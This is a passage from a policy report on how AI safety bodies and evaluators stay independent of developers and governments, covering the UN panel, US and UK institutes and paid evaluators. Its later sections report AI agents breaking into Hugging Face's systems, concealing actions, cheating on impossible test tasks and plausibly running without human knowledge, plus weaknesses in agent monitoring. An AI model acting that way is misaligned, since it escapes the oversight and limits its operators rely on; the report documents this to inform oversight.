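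This tells readers who is responsible for the opinions, but not who pays the people who hold them. A professor whose laboratory is funded by a developer's grant still has that grant when she writes in her own capacity. Neither the update nor the opening pages of the report, which include the acknowledgements and an account of its origins, mention company funding, shareholdings, recusals or suspended work. Some contributors may have made declarations to the governor's office or to their universities, which have their own rules, but a reader of the report would not know whether they had.

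Nothing suggests that a company steered the conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers publish more about their systems and supported outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, all of which developers might find inconvenient. They took no position on any particular bill. Like SecureBio's critical assessment, these recommendations are better evidence against suppression than against drift.

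The working group invited comments on its draft and received more than 60 submissions. It promised not to publish them or attribute them to anyone, although some contributors published their own. This promise may have encouraged frankness, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies asked for changes and got them. A short list of which sector requested each major change would have helped outsiders check this without naming anyone.

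### A $2 million grant and a nine-month report

California's experts took almost nine months to write their report. A developer might give a university laboratory $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year. A year later, a government might ask the laboratory's director to lead a nine-month report on rules for the most advanced models. If she agreed and suspended the grant for those nine months, the laboratory would have to do without $375,000.

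The gap may be smaller in practice. Suppose $300,000 of that sum was for salaries and $75,000 was for computing. The laboratory does not need the computing while the project is suspended. If its staff spend a third of their time on the report, the government should pay for that time anyway, which covers $100,000 of the salaries. The laboratory then needs $200,000 to cover the rest.

The laboratory could pay salaries from its reserves during the suspension, but then only rich laboratories could afford to accept public mandates. The university could pay, though it may have agreements with the same developer. A charitable foundation might help if its donors do not own shares in AI companies. The developer could offer to keep paying the salaries as a courtesy, but that would defeat the purpose of the suspension. The government that commissioned the report is the best candidate, because it benefits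 from an independent author and can budget for the salaries from the start. Officials may dislike paying for staff whose research they did not choose. They could limit the payment to existing contracts and ask those staff to work on public projects in the meantime.

The suspended $375,000 is also the smaller part of the director's financial interest. When she starts the report, $1.5 million of the grant is still unpaid, and what happens to it depends on the terms of the suspension.

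| After the report | The laboratory gives up | Still to come | Could a harsh report put it at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides whether to restart the grant | Possibly everything | Up to $1.5 million | Yes |
| The grant must restart and ends nine months later than planned | Nothing | $1.5 million | No |
| The grant must restart but ends on the original date | $375,000 | $1.125 million | No |
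| The grant ends for good | $1.5 million | Nothing | Only the hope of a new grant |

The first arrangement is the worst, although it would look respectable to the public. The director would take no money while she wrote, but four times the suspended amount would depend on the goodwill of a company affected by her findings. A guaranteed restart is much safer and costs the laboratory little. Ending the grant would separate her from the company most fully, but few laboratories would accept a mandate on those terms, and she could still apply for a new grant the day after publication.

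A cooling-off period deals with that last problem. If it also kept the old grant suspended, one extra year would raise the funding gap from $375,000 to $875,000. A three-year period, like the one that barred Wall Street's monitors from taking other work from the banks they had monitored, would outlast the grant. It therefore makes sense to let a guaranteed grant restart after the report and apply the cooling-off period only to new money, jobs and paid advice.

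There is little evidence on how long such a period should be. A year seems a reasonable minimum for the leader of a report, since it separates her next grant application from the findings. The period should be longer if the government is still deciding how to respond, because officials may ask her to explain or defend her conclusions while they draft the law. Contributors who wrote only one chapter or only reviewed a draft could have a shorter period or none.

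The government should also check for conflicts of interest that predate the mandate. The alcohol trial's problems began years before the first payment, so clean accounts for the nine months would not be enough. Before appointing the director, officials could ask her to disclose her contacts with developers over the previous two years, including any grants still under discussion.

### Would strict rules exclude the best experts?

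Strict rules could leave a government with independent authors who lack relevant expertise. Since companies build most of the notable models, many of the people who understand these systems have worked for a developer or received funding from one. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. A rule against any past or present tie would probably have excluded many local experts, and a report that misunderstood how developers test their models would be of little use.

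A commission can learn from experts without letting them decide its conclusions. It can question them in public, ask them to check a draft for technical errors, and publish their written advice along with their interests. California already kept reviewers separate from authors. A commission could apply its strictest rules only to the few people who choose the questions and approve the findings, and let a researcher with a current grant write a technical annex that others review.

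The claim that only one person can do the work also needs testing. Officials at NIH's alcohol institute chose their investigator before the competition opened, so nobody found out whether a good team without those contacts would have applied. A government could advertise the post, see who applies, and accept a conflicted leader only if the unconflicted candidates clearly lack the necessary knowledge. It should then publish its reasons.

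Current employees may also be less useful than they seem, because their employers can restrict what they publish. Former employees are freer to speak, but what they know about a developer's models and tests soon goes out of date. Making them wait three years before advising a government would waste most of that knowledge. A government that wanted recent knowledge could accept them sooner if they had sold their shares and agreed not to return to the industry for a year after the report.

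## The independence of public AI safety bodies

Rules on grants, recusal and cooling-off periods protect a government's experts from companies with a stake in the findings, but not from the government itself. The government may be trying to attract investment from a developer, and its security officials may want to keep a model's abilities secret.

A public body needs to be independent of both industry and government. It is independent of industry if developers cannot influence what it studies, concludes or publishes, and independent of government if the officials or states that gave it the mandate cannot do so once they have set the task. A body can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a minister may be able to shelve a state laboratory's reports even if its staff have never taken a company's money, while a university centre that depends on developers' grants can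 ignore the minister but may still worry about its sponsors.

Making a safety body more independent of companies can make it less independent of government, and vice versa. Public money replaces a developer's grant but makes the body more dependent on the treasury. Governments that promise not to interfere with scientists may also fail to set rules on their ties to companies, as they did at the United Nations.

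### How the UN panel got its members but few rules

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly resolution that founded the panel allows no more than two members from the same country or employer, and no UN staff. The Secretary-General proposes a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates.

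Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against the list of experts for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The panel's Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that also builds AI models. His job ties him to both an AI developer and a government, so a conflict-of-interest rule would need to cover both kinds of tie.

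The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the resolution contains no procedure for a government to recall someone early. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a whole is less secure, because the Assembly may decide whether to continue it during a review at its 82nd session, which opens in 2027. The panel is due to publish its first comprehensive report that year, and governments that read it could end the panel, even though they can't easily remove individual members over it.

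Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* why the panel has so few rules. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel for administrative and governance guidance, and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the working rules to the panel's chairs.

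At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, an assembly of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The same governments help choose the panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. IPCC scientists therefore have firmer rules on outside interests but are far more exposed to government influence. Their reports also take six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. The UN's AI panel reports every year and can issue shorter thematic briefs in between, though Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

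By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, a research leader at Google DeepMind, a research director at Meta and the chief scientist of Salesforce. Several other members have founded or run smaller AI firms. The four can't outvote the other 36, and they know things about advanced models that most academics don't. But the resolution doesn't specify whether one of them may draft a passage about their employer's products.

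The final UN General Assembly text requires members to disclose all conflicts of interest, both as candidates and after their appointment. One draft from June 2025 only encouraged disclosure, and the next required it. The final rule covers financial, professional and personal interests, which seems broad enough. However, the text does not require declarations to be published, specify when a member must step aside, or make anyone responsible for assessing the declarations.

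### What the July 2026 report disclosed

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors, none of them an AI developer: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat, the UN staff who support the panel, acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without these contributions. Under the resolution that created the panel, the Secretary-General must support it "within existing resources", so the panel depends on voluntary gifts. The report does not give amounts or say which donors gave money and which gave help in kind.

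The panel's members had full discretion over the content, and each had promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on substance and to their university on administrative matters. This separation is limited but sensible, because the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat and handles the fundraising, has policy aims of its own.

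According to Oweke, member states had not wanted the digital office to run the secretariat. They preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donors. The eventual arrangement is a compromise in which officials from the digital office coordinate and staff from several other agencies serve as rapporteurs.

### The Umeå researchers' criticisms

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not established the panel's independence (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They objected that naming donors does not manage their influence, and that readers also need to know the sums donated, the conditions attached and each panel member's interests. They added that the report's omission of these details is not evidence of capture.

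They find it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's findings or set its agenda. The doubt about filtering seems too strong. The report states that the panel controlled its content, and the UN's FAQ says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The resolution contains nothing comparable to the climate panel's line-by-line approval by governments. The concern about the agenda is fairer, since the annual report has to be ready for a diplomatic meeting whose date the panel does not choose.

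Tucker and colleagues also look at whose evidence the panel uses. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its report relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. One example is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, which does not build models but needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased ones. A panel that summarises existing research cannot avoid some dependence on companies, because they produce so much of it. It could still mark which findings come from a developer and which an outsider has reproduced.

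They also ask why the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. Those members may have persuaded the others on the merits, but readers cannot tell without an account of how the panel ranked its topics. This kind of influence can occur without company money, so even a complete list of donors would not reveal it.

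The critics make five proposals. They think the panel could carry out the first three itself, and that the last two depend on member states and the UN secretariat.

| Proposal | What the UN's texts provide so far |
|---|---|
| Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements | A statement that the report represents a broad consensus |
| Publish meeting summaries, submissions and responses to outside experts | A count of meetings: one three-day plenary and more than 60 online |
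| Show where members disagree and how confident they are | A note that no member has to endorse every point |
| Publish members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations; create a standing conflicts committee with recusal rules | Compulsory disclosure by members; donors' names |
| Pool donations, and separate the science from the secretariat | Drafting staff who answer to the panel on content |

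The fourth proposal would probably do the most good, and the panel can begin it without waiting for governments. The resolution does not forbid members from publishing their declarations, and the chairs can write a recusal rule because governments left procedure to them. Pooling donations would be harder to arrange. It would stop anyone from linking a national donation to a particular output, but a pool with four contributors would still depend on each of them.

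The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel would have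 been unlikely to publish these findings if it wanted to protect the industry.

Four days later, Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the same report, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is not an admission that anyone changed a finding.

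Published documents support one link in the allegation. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The disclosure did not give the size of the investment. This donor to the panel has therefore held a stake in a developer whose products the panel's work covers. The July report mentioned the donor but not the stake. The donor list does not establish a tie to OpenAI's funders, and it covers only gifts to the panel itself. The members' declarations would be the place to look for the donors to their universities, companies and non-profits.

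It is unclear how a financial interest in Anthropic would influence the brief. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its shareholders might welcome a harsh brief about OpenAI's agents. But the brief also criticises current training methods in general, which is bad for every developer. The conflict of interest exists, but its severity is unknown because so little is known about the sums. The brief's content shows no sign of favouring the industry.

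The UN's published account of its safeguards does not fully answer the allegation. The FAQ says that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, and that this helps keep the panel's advice impartial. Confidential disclosure does help if someone assesses the disclosures and acts on them, but outsiders can't check whether anyone does.

On the day of the brief's release, Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, was asked about a former Anthropic employee's warnings that AI might kill everyone. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* also quotes the two co-chairs, neither of whom works for a developer, making similar appeals for calmer discussion, so her view was not unusual among her colleagues. A reasonable outsider could still wonder about a developer's executive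 playing down alarm on behalf of a UN body. Such questions will keep coming up, and a published recusal rule would give outsiders something to consult.

### How three other bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare how openly other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes individual experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

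| Body | Who can see a member's interests | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Anyone | Whether a named expert's declaration is complete, and whether it fits the expert's role |
| WHO | Readers of disclosures for a particular meeting or report | Whether the declared interests bear on that subject |
| IPCC | A standing committee | That a review procedure exists |
| UN AI panel | The UN | That members have a duty to disclose |

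Under the European approach, rivals, journalists and former colleagues can read an expert's declaration of interests, and they may notice a missing consultancy that a committee would not know about. However, some people will refuse to serve if strangers can read about their investments. The climate panel avoids that problem by keeping declarations private, which requires the public to trust its committee.

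Confidential review is easier to defend for climate science than for AI. A climate report has hundreds of authors and passes through several rounds of review, so one author's shares in an oil company can have only limited influence on it. The UN's AI panel has 40 members who work quickly in a field where many experts receive company money. The Umeå researchers also recommend the European end of the range, because the panel's own report warns about concentrated power and because they think itemised declarations best suit the panel's mandate. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names of companies and donors, give the sums in broad bands, and leave out family members' names.

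### The American centre in 2026

In the United States, the pressure on publicly mandated testing came mostly from the government. The Commerce Department's centre, which began 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name adopts "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

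In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had arrived only days earlier, to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials attributed the move to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Because the director would have been judging Anthropic's competitors, he would have needed to sell any shares and stay out of some decisions, but these ordinary measures would have let him keep the job. If the officials are right, the government treated a tie to industry as a question of political loyalty, which made the centre less independent of government without clearly making it more independent of industry.

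In May the centre announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, but White House officials told it to take the announcement down. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally.

The next director stayed for a few months. After he resigned, the head of the centre's parent institute also served as acting director, the Associated Press reports. By August, the centre, which had a budget of $10 million, had lost two directors and stopped publishing public reports within about four months. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

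CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a story by The Information, reported in October that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press cited two former officials as saying that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

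This arrangement has some advantages. A tester whose findings reach the president's advisers directly may have more effect than one who publishes reports that nobody reads. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring more money. Some secrecy is justified, since a report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Security agencies may also know of targets that civilian testers don't.

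Informal reporting is worse than a formal line of command, which would at least establish who may order a change to a report and who must answer for it in Congress. If an adviser suggests by telephone that a finding sounds alarmist, there may be no order to disclose. Critics also worry that officials could mute findings in deference to the technology industry. An adviser who wants American companies to move fast could press the centre to soften findings that would hurt a developer, even if the developer never contacted the centre.

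OpenAI was more supportive of the centre keeping its powers than parts of the government were, and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, warned that excessive testing by anyone could slow deployment. Developers gain from a competent tester, because a good report reassures customers and a single federal process is easier to satisfy than several. They may also prefer a civilian agency they know to security officials who could delay a release. That preference deserves some suspicion, but it doesn't make the centre's work less sound.

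A statute like the one proposed in H.R. 9363 would make the centre harder to abolish. Because the order left the centre in existence, the statute would have helped little in June unless it also required the centre to publish. Congress could require a public version of every assessment within, say, 60 days of a model's release. Security officials could remove dangerous details, but the centre would have to state that they had done so, and Congress would see the full text. Officials would then have to justify each cut instead of stopping publication altogether.

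### Britain's access and who can refuse it

The UK's AI Security Institute has more money, and there is no sign that ministers have stopped it publishing. Its weak point is access, which developers give voluntarily. In September 2026 that arrangement failed at least once and perhaps twice.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first letting the institute test it, though it had let similar American bodies do so. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. The institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

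On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources, cited by ITPro, said the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the account when ITPro published it.

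If the report is accurate, the second case was more a delay than an outright refusal, because the Americans wanted to go first. The delay still matters because once a model is on sale, the institute can test it like any customer but can no longer warn the developer before the public starts using it. The institute also loses the deeper access that often comes with pre-release work.

The two cases also call for different remedies because the reasons behind them differ. British officials told the Financial Times that the Mythos decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. If a company refuses access for commercial reasons, a British law could give it a reason to agree by making access a condition of selling the model in the UK. If the company's own government asks it to wait, it would face conflicting demands from two governments, and it might simply release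 the model in Britain later. A legal right of access therefore protects a public body against developers much better than against a foreign state. The institute's public response was conciliatory, as one would expect from a body that will need access to the next model. A spokesperson stressed that it continues to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The institute's other link to developers is the movement of staff. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because the institute is part of a government department, its staff must follow the general rules for British civil servants, which require them to declare interests that could conflict with their duties. For up to two years after they leave, they may need permission to take certain jobs, depending on their seniority and the post. The department can impose a waiting period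 or forbid them to lobby former colleagues.

Rules of this kind guard mainly against officials who sell their contacts or inside information. But a developer wants a tester for her skills, and the risk arises while she is still at the institute and hoping for an offer, so a lobbying ban does not address it. The institute could also require a tester who starts talking to a developer about a job to hand that developer's models to a colleague the same day, and bar new recruits from assessing a former employer until they have sold their shares in it. A long ban on joining any AI company would be more thorough, but it would make recruitment much harder when the institute already pays far less than companies offer.

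### The European Union and New York

The European Union's AI Act addresses both problems. It provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so the Google DeepMind and Meta employees who sit on the UN panel would not qualify. Each expert must publicly declare their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission's AI Office must manage conflicts of interest.

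The Act also gives this panel indirect access to information. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk and ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. No other body in this section has comparable access. But these legal powers belong to the Commission, which might not use them if it is worried about trade relations or investment. Experts also serve renewable two-year terms, so the Commission decides whether to keep one who causes it trouble. A single longer term would give experts less reason to please the Commission.

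The independence rule will be hardest to apply to university researchers. Employees of a developer are easy to exclude, but most of the relevant professors have looser ties, such as computing credits from one company and a former student at another, and the Commission has to judge which of these are too close. Public declarations at least let outsiders see which ties it has accepted.

New York launched a statewide AI research centre at SUNY Binghamton, a public university, in November 2026. *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) describes its remit as testing frontier systems independently. A White House adviser cannot order a state centre to stop publishing, which gives it a clear advantage over the federal one. Whether it is independent of industry will depend on who funds it and on what terms. State money would free it from developers but expose it to the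 legislature's budget negotiations. Private gifts would raise the question of what shares the donors own, and a developer's computing credits would make the centre a customer of a company it tests. The centre could settle much of this early by publishing the amount and conditions of every contribution. It will also need models to test, and its remit does not entitle it to receive them before release.

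### Which powers protect against which pressure

Four powers would cover most of the pressures on these bodies, though each leaves something open.

| Power | Protection from developers | Protection from the mandating government | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure budget over several years | The body can refuse grants and credits | Officials cannot punish a report by cutting next year's money | Money cannot buy an unreleased model |
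| Legal right of access | A developer cannot threaten to withdraw its models | Little, if the government holds the right and can decline to use it | Foreign governments, and models not yet on the market |
| Right to publish | A developer cannot veto findings | Officials cannot shelve findings | Drift in what the body chooses to study |
| Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct | Companies gain little by lobbying for a dismissal | Officials cannot replace a director who displeases them | Hopes of reappointment or of a later job |

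The right order of reforms depends on where a body is weakest. For the American centre, a fixed term would have mattered most in April and a right to publish in June. A budget ten times larger would have prevented neither event, and might have given the White House more reason to take control. The British institute would gain most from a legal right of access, though the September requests show that such a right has limits. The UN panel already has fixed terms and control over what it publishes, but it needs a budget that does not depend on four donors, and it has no way to examine a developer's work. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) points out that no multilateral body has technical staff able to do this. A right of access would be of little use to the panel until it had such staff.

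The powers also depend on one another. A body that has a right of access but no right to publish can only advise the government privately. Without access, it can publish freely, but only about old models. A secure budget protects the institution, but unless its head has a fixed term, officials can replace the person who decides how to spend the money.

None of these four protections addresses conflicts of interest. A director with a guaranteed budget, full access, freedom to publish and a seven-year term could still own a million dollars in shares in a developer, and the same powers that protect an honest director from interference would make her very hard to correct. Governments that grant this much independence have good reason to ask for more openness in return, starting with public declarations of interests and a conflicts committee whose members the director does not appoint.

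## Evaluators paid by the companies they assess

Public institutes test only some models. Developers also use private evaluators and often pay them, so an evaluator may get part of its income from the company it assesses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that true independence requires more than going unpaid, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report also has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

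### When softening a report pays

A small calculation shows when that worry gives an evaluator a reason to soften its findings. Suppose it has found something embarrassing and can either report it plainly or tone it down. Plain reporting makes the developer less likely to hire it again, while toning the finding down carries a risk that somebody will notice. Softening pays when

*d × V > c × L*

Here *d* is how much criticism lowers the evaluator's chance of being rehired, *V* is the value of the future work, *c* is the chance of being caught softening the report, and *L* is what the evaluator would lose if caught, for example because other clients leave.

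Suppose criticizing a company cuts an evaluator's chance of being rehired from 90% to 60%, and the future work is worth $3 million. Criticism then costs the evaluator $900,000 on average. If softening the report carries a 10% chance of being caught, and being caught would cost $5 million, softening costs $500,000 on average. The evaluator is $400,000 better off softening the report, even though being caught would cost more than the future work is worth. The advantage would disappear if the chance of being caught reached 18%.

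In AI safety, the chance that a careless evaluator will be exposed is probably low. A bankruptcy can expose a careless financial auditor, but an AI model may never cause an accident even if an evaluator understated its risks, and its developer may replace it within months.

Changing one number at a time shows what different safeguards do. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Average cost of plain reporting | Average cost of softening | Does softening pay? |
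|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.9 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Fee for this report is the same whatever it concludes | $0.9 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| A cap on income from one client halves the future work | $0.45 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Inspections double the chance of being caught | $0.9 million | $1 million | No |
| No fees, but future access to models is worth $2 million | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
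| The developer cannot choose its evaluator | Nothing | $0.5 million | No |

A fixed fee doesn't change anything in the table because the evaluator's incentive comes from the prospect of another contract. Banning pay that depends on results is still worthwhile because such pay would add a second incentive.

The calculation leaves out professional integrity. Many evaluators would presumably refuse to hide a serious danger for $400,000, and some took up the work because advanced AI frightens them. But integrity protects better against suppressing findings than against gradually softening them. Mild softening is also harder to catch, so evaluators probably have the strongest incentive to make the changes that outsiders are least likely to notice.

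Developers can reply that they have reasons to hire strict evaluators. A company that wants to find faults before its customers do would waste money on a lenient test, and approval from an evaluator known to approve everything reassures nobody. These incentives would make *d* small or even negative in the calculation. Like the claim that developers want safe products, this argument is strongest for faults they can fix cheaply. It is weaker when the evaluator's reports are confidential and customers cannot tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

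### Apollo charges and METR does not

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether AI systems deceive people, generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants evaluation to grow into an industry modelled on larger, established ones, and thinks evaluators should be paid fairly at least until other mechanisms look promising.

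Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation, and it turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo's ban on grants and investments limits how much a client can offer it. A developer might spend a few hundred thousand dollars on a test but many millions on a grant, so the hope of a grant could influence an evaluator more than its fees do. SecureBio manages that risk with a firewall between its divisions, while Apollo avoids it by refusing the money. The ban on investments has become more relevant since January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that has a public purpose written into its charter and can sell shares.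 Apollo can still hope for the same client's next contract, so its policy reduces *V* but doesn't eliminate it.

METR does not accept compensation for evaluating models or reviewing developers' risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says independent funding has let it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. *Why donate?* says METR cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The rule as stated there does not mention former employees or investors.

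Refusing developers' fees makes it harder for an evaluator to pay for the staff it needs. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's Elizabeth Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work for a developer, and it has to use donors' money to compete with developers' salaries.

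METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million from donors in the six months to August 2026. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the growth somewhat if donors will pay their commitments over several years, but it shows that an evaluator can refuse developers' fees and still expand.

METR's reliance on donors doesn't show that every evaluator could do without company payments. METR is one of the best-known organisations in the field, and a new group testing for a less dramatic risk would struggle to raise as much. If donors had to pay for all testing, their interests would also determine which risks got tested, and profitable companies would get the testing for free. Charging the company that profits from the model, as Apollo does, could support many more evaluators, but METR's approach makes a reassuring report much easier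 to believe.

METR does, however, accept "significant free tokens" (units of model usage) from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay more for its other work too. Apollo charges fees but may be more cautious on this point, because its published conditions ban miscellaneous grants, though they don't mention free usage.

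METR's record offers some evidence that developers will keep working with an evaluator that criticizes them. In March 2026 it reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic still let METR review one of its risk reports in May and test Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. OpenAI let a METR employee look for weaknesses in its monitoring in October, two months after METR had published an unflattering account of what OpenAI's agents did. METR has also kept its access while refusing fees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge.

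These cases suggest that the penalty for criticism can be small. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that would stop a product launch, and a developer that cuts off an evaluator does not have to announce it. METR may also have kept its access partly through careful wording, a possibility it has discussed openly.

### METR's unpaid inquiry at OpenAI

The discussion comes from METR's inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

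METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. That is about 3% of what METR received in 2024, or about 0.6% of its recent commitments, so losing that access would hardly have threatened the organisation.

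METR could have paid for ordinary usage, but only OpenAI could grant two exceptions that the investigators received. It raised the limit on the text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, and it gave them a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual cybersecurity filters, which had been blocking their work.

The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

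The investigators then checked how complete the data were by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. An outsider who receives data from the company under investigation can rarely make such a check. It was possible here because the messages and the transcripts were overlapping records of the same events.

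The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because the company had deactivated it and closed it to everyone, including OpenAI's own researchers.

The inquiry covered the agents' conduct much more fully than OpenAI's. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did from 26 June to 13 July and why. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, how it was investigating, and what it planned to fix.

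OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was sensible because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The answer also shifts some attention from OpenAI's model to a test that other people wrote. METR disclosed that OpenAI had requested the question, so readers can take that into account.

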